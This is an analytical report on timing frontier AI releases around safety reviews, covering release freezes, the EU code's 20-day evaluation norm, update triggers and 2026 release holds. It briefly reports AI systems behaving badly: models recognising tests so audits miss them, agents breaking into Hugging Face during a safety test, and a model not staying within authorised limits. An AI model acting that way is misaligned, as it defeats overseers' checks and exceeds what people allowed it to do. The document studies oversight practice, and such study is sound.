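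OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The pilot covers one training run, so even a thorough result would apply to the next run only if someone compared the two. Still, METR can choose its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which is much more than an outside tester could do with a finished checkpoint and a week of access.

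### The model that breaks the assumptions

An assessment that covers several models can be right about most of them and still miss an important exception. Suppose a company trains ten models under one assessment, and each has an independent 3% chance of breaking an assumption that the assessment depends on. The company could truthfully report that a typical model is low-risk, but the chance that at least one model breaks an assumption is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

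The usual reply is to add update triggers, events that require the company to review the assessment's conclusion. Anthropic's lists of conditions are a detailed example. If a light audit of every new model catches 80% of the exceptions, the chance that at least one of the ten models is an undetected exception falls from 26% to about 6%. This is a large improvement for a few days of testing per model, but it assumes that the audit catches later exceptions as reliably as earlier ones. A later exception may pass because it is better at recognising tests.

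Triggers that a company can check before training are the most useful. Engineers know how much reinforcement learning they plan to do, so they can tell in advance whether a run will exceed the fivefold limit, and reviewers can prepare. Another of Anthropic's triggers reopens an assessment after a model that passed its audit attempts something egregious. This is much less useful because the warning may come too late.

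Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has been met. "Dramatically lower" capability and a "significant" improvement are open to interpretation, and staff who want to use a new model have a reason to argue that the existing assessment still covers it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted some details of how Opus 4.1 compared with Opus 4. The company could give the decision to a team that doesn't need the model, and tell an outside reviewer each time it concludes that a new model is covered.

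A trigger also needs a consequence. In the pilot, Anthropic expected a large jump in reasoning ability to require a full revision and renewed approval of the report. The equivalent list for Opus 4.6 doesn't mention this. Neither list requires staff to stop using a model while the company revises its argument, so a new model could remain in wide use for weeks after everyone agrees that the old assessment doesn't cover it. The company could prevent this by treating such a model as unassessed and limiting it to a small, closely supervised group until the revision is ready.

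No list of triggers will be complete. The pilot's list of examples doesn't include a model's awareness of being tested, yet that was the main reason Haiku 4.5 fell outside the scope. Anthropic's staff noticed the problem late in the outside review and excluded the model anyway.

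## Making the release wait for the review

If no existing assessment covers a new model, the company can hold the model back until reviewers have assessed it. In the simplest version, the company chooses a release candidate, stops changing it, gives it to the reviewers and releases nothing until they finish. Customers then get exactly the model the reviewers examined.

In the invented timeline, the company would freeze checkpoint A in week 0 and release it in week 7, when the review ends. Developers could still produce B and C, but neither would reach customers without its own review. The drawback is that customers would get an older model. If time horizons double every four months, the company's best model in week 7 might have a horizon about 1.3 times as long as A's.

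The company has to freeze the safeguards, tools and system prompt along with the weights, so that reviewers examine the same combination customers will get. It also has to keep that version running after its own staff have moved on to a newer one.

### Freezing, delaying and pausing

Freezing a candidate stops changes to one model while other research continues. Delaying a release makes customers wait longer for a model, whether or not the company keeps changing it. Pausing training stops the company from producing new checkpoints.

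| Action | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the candidate | Reviewers and customers get the same model | Staff may be using newer models that nobody has reviewed |
| Delaying the release | Reviewers have time to finish before customers get access | The company may replace the reviewed checkpoint before the launch |
| Pausing training | No new checkpoint overtakes the review | Existing models stay in use unless the company withdraws them |

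Delaying a release without freezing the candidate can make the mismatch worse. If the company postpones its launch by four weeks but keeps training, the released model will have four more weeks of training that the review didn't cover. If the company freezes the candidate but doesn't delay the release, reviewers get the right model but may not have time to assess it properly.

A company does not need to pause training just to make sure the model it releases is the one it reviewed. Pausing makes more sense when training or internal testing is itself dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

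A freeze also has to allow for repairs. Suppose a full review takes seven weeks and has a 30% chance of finding a fault that requires a change to the weights. If every repair leads to another full review with the same 30% chance, reviewing will take ten weeks on average (7 ÷ 0.7), not counting the repairs. If a two-week retest is enough after each repair, the average is just under eight weeks. Before the review begins, the company should decide which repairs need only a retest, because almost any repair can seem minor once a launch date is at risk.

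### The 20-day norm

The best-known guidance on how long to wait is in the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies to give both internal and external evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, they describe "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as biological attacks or people losing control of a model.

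Twenty business days is four weeks, less than the six to eight weeks a thorough review might take, but those four weeks cover only the evaluations.

The code gives the 20-day figure as an example, so it isn't a strict minimum. A company could argue that a familiar test needs less time, and an evaluator could argue that a new method needs more. The passage also doesn't require the company to stop changing the model during those 20 days. Elsewhere, the code calls for a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A company could therefore test one checkpoint for four weeks and release a later one if its margin covered the difference.

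According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using existing tools and public benchmarks. They usually can't develop new methods or rerun failed tests. With longer access they can do both, but the company has to assign staff to oversee the work and may have to delay the release. The paper also warns that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the one the company deploys.

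That warning is a strong argument for freezing the candidate. If training continues during the review, giving evaluators more time makes their findings more reliable but less relevant to the released model. Freezing the candidate removes this tradeoff, so the company only has to decide whether more reliable findings justify delaying the release.

Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter review. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment. Evaluators who see only the finished replies may need thousands of attempts to estimate how often the model gives a rare, dangerous answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can also see the probabilities can get statistically useful results from fewer attempts. Deeper access doesn't help much with work that is slow for other reasons, such as recruiting volunteers for an uplift trial.

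A standard called AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics being evaluated and recommends sharing relevant information about training, known weaknesses and the company's own test results. Charnock and colleagues suggest that following such standards can reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms. If they settle the terms before the company freezes a candidate, they won't have to spend any of the waiting period negotiating.

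### The code's legal force and exceptions

The European code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A signatory that gave its evaluators ten days wouldn't automatically have broken the law, but it might have to explain why ten days were enough.

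The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later and for existing models two years later. A further regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. The regulation covers how the Commission evaluates models, how companies must give it access and how it conducts proceedings that may lead to fines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

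The code requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it first puts a model on the European market. The company can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. If it later makes a deliberate change that seriously undermines its safety argument, it has to complete another full assessment before releasing the change. Further post-training could trigger this rule if it materially altered what the model can do. This makes it harder for a company to launch a carefully reviewed model and replace it with a much more capable one a week later. But the company initially judges whether a change is large enough to require another full assessment.

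Samwald and colleagues waive outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already established as a safe reference. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship probably wouldn't, so the models that most need review would tend to wait longest.

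A company can also go without outside evaluation if it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when judging the risk. The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the company made the call only once it had a release candidate, finding evaluators could take as long as the evaluation.

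If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit its full model report up to 15 business days late. It must first provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The extra time is only for writing the full report, because the company must still finish the risk assessment before the release.

### Reporting how long reviewers had

Outsiders can't tell whether a release waited for its review unless the company publishes some dates. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which companies would state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. A general statement meets the minimum, but full credit requires a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of days.

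In the standard's invented example, a company finishes its tests by 23 December. Its evaluation team discusses the results and forms a recommendation between 1 and 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January, 33 days after testing ended. McCaslin and colleagues regard a gap of only hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management.

STREAM assesses how well a company reports its tests, not whether it tested well. A company could get full credit on this item for disclosing that its safety team had three hours to test the model. Under the standard, companies should also report the exact model version they tested. With both facts, readers could tell a careful review of an old checkpoint from a rushed review of the released one.

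### Three holds in 2026

In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) summarises news reports that two White House offices made the decision because of concerns about hacking. Similar concerns had blocked deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable earlier that month. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

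According to Axios, the release of GPT-5.6 was delayed partly so the government could finish building its own framework for testing models. The release was therefore waiting, in part, for a review process that didn't fully exist yet. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, around the time of these reports, so the unfinished review was probably the government's rather than METR's. The delay applied only to general release. Approved customers could use the model, and the reported terms didn't require OpenAI to freeze it.

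OpenAI's hold in August was a pause in training. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security attributed the hold to cyber risks.

OpenAI held back the run in August because of the Hugging Face attack and preliminary findings about Astra's cyber abilities. The run hadn't yet produced a model to release, so OpenAI wasn't delaying a release until a review was finished. The hold also doesn't appear to have depended on the announcement that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, because OpenAI restarted the run four days before announcing it.

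The third case came in September, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), and OpenAI acted on that result. More time for the same tests wouldn't have solved the problem, because OpenAI needed to change the model or its safeguards and then test again.

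Of the three holds, only the GPT-5.6 hold resembled a release waiting for a review, and a government imposed it. The GPT-6.1 decision is better evidence that a review can stop a release when its findings arrive in time. But the public learned of the decision from a news report about internal tests, so outsiders had little basis for judging how serious the problem was or what would count as fixing it.

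### Revenue and competition

The most obvious objection to waiting is that it costs money. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. A review of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days and would cost the company $140 million in delayed or lost revenue. If a rival launches first, some customers may never come back.

A regular schedule would limit the loss. A company that froze a new candidate every six weeks and reviewed each one for seven weeks would still release a model every six weeks, though each would be seven weeks old at launch. The reviews would overlap for one week in every six, so the company would need enough reviewers to work on two models at once. That could be difficult when outside evaluators are already struggling to keep up.

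Competition is harder for one company to deal with alone. If time horizons double every four months, a rival that skipped a four-week wait could offer a model with a time horizon about 17% longer. Customers might not notice the difference in everyday use, but the company that waited couldn't be sure of that.

If every developer had to wait the same time, none would gain an advantage by skipping the review. The European code comes closest to such a rule, but it gives 20 days only as an example, and not every major developer has signed. The American holds on Fable and GPT-5.6 applied to individual companies. Hashim welcomed the government's willingness to act but objected that it had no defined standards for deciding when a model was safe to release. Altman told the government that the improvised rules were "not our preferred long term model", and Google proposed audits of frontier models under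 government oversight.

Unpredictable restrictions can also harm customers. Hashim reports that Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government over its bans on Fable and Mythos, claiming that the harm to its business was "existential". Analysts at the National Security Agency, who had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to it during the government's dispute with Anthropic. A fixed waiting period would be less disruptive because customers could plan for it, although it would still delay their access to the model.

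A common rule can't remove the incentive to avoid it. A developer in a country with no waiting period could release sooner, and if it published its weights, nobody could reliably withdraw the model afterwards. That is a reason to extend the rule to as many developers as possible. It's also a reason to take extra care with open-weight models, because a fault that reviewers find after release may be impossible to repair in every copy.

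### Delayed fixes and newer internal models

Waiting for the review can leave customers with a worse model. Astra, for example, misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, so on that measure alone, customers would have been better off getting it sooner. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so releasing it early would have increased the risk from hacking.

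A company can often repair the model customers already use while the new one stays frozen. If testers discover a jailbreak, for example, developers can update the classifier around the old model to block it. Under the European code, a stricter classifier wouldn't by itself require a new full assessment, because it doesn't normally undermine the safety argument.

An exception for urgent fixes needs clear limits, or a company could release a new model and call it a safety update. The exception could cover changes that only tighten a safeguard, with a quick test to check that ordinary requests still work. New weights would have to wait for the review unless leaving the old ones in use was clearly more dangerous than releasing the new ones unreviewed. This would sometimes delay a useful improvement that developers had trained into the same checkpoint as new capabilities.

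Freezing a release candidate doesn't reduce the risks from newer models that staff are using. By one estimate, Anthropic's internal Model 4 was nearly three months ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. A longer review before release would also leave the public further behind in understanding what models the company has.

Under the European code, companies should use or continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the first full assessment, for which the code gives 20 days as an example of how long evaluators might have, isn't due until the model is about to go on the market. OpenAI's separate review before internal use helps fill this gap. A stricter company could limit staff to models that had passed a full review and keep new checkpoints in isolated testing. This would slow its research, but less than stopping training would.

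### Keeping the wait from shortening the review

When a release has to wait for a review, everyone who wants the release has a reason to hurry the reviewers. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators often work under intense commercial time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A strict rule against releasing unreviewed models could therefore lead to worse reviews if the company decides when a review is finished.

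A fixed minimum period would reduce this pressure, because finishing the tests early wouldn't bring the launch forward. But the minimum could easily become the usual maximum. According to Charnock and colleagues, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days as of January 2026. This suggests that evaluators who need more time shouldn't assume they will get it, though it doesn't establish that the code caused companies to stop at 20.

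Before testing, reviewers can also write down which results would change their conclusion. STREAM asks companies to say whether they did this, either by publishing the criteria or by sharing them with a credible outsider. In its invented example, a company tells the British and American government testing bodies in advance which combinations of scores would put its model in a higher risk category. Managers can still argue for a different interpretation once the results arrive, but they have to do so openly.

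The best way to shorten the wait without weakening the review is to prepare before the candidate exists. Suppose that, in the invented timeline, three of the seven weeks are spent building tests, settling terms with evaluators and gathering facts about the company's safeguards. The company could do this work during weeks 0 to 4, using checkpoint A to debug the tests. It could freeze checkpoint B in week 4, review it for four weeks and release it in week 8, the original launch date. Customers would get a model with about three weeks less training than C. If the company insisted on releasing C, which it chose in week 7, the launch would move to week 11.

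Preparation won't always save that much time. Evaluators may find they need new experiments once they see the model, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. If this happened with checkpoint B, the company would have to extend the wait or release the model without the evidence it had planned to get. It should tell customers from the start that the launch date depends on the review, so that moving the date doesn't break a promise.
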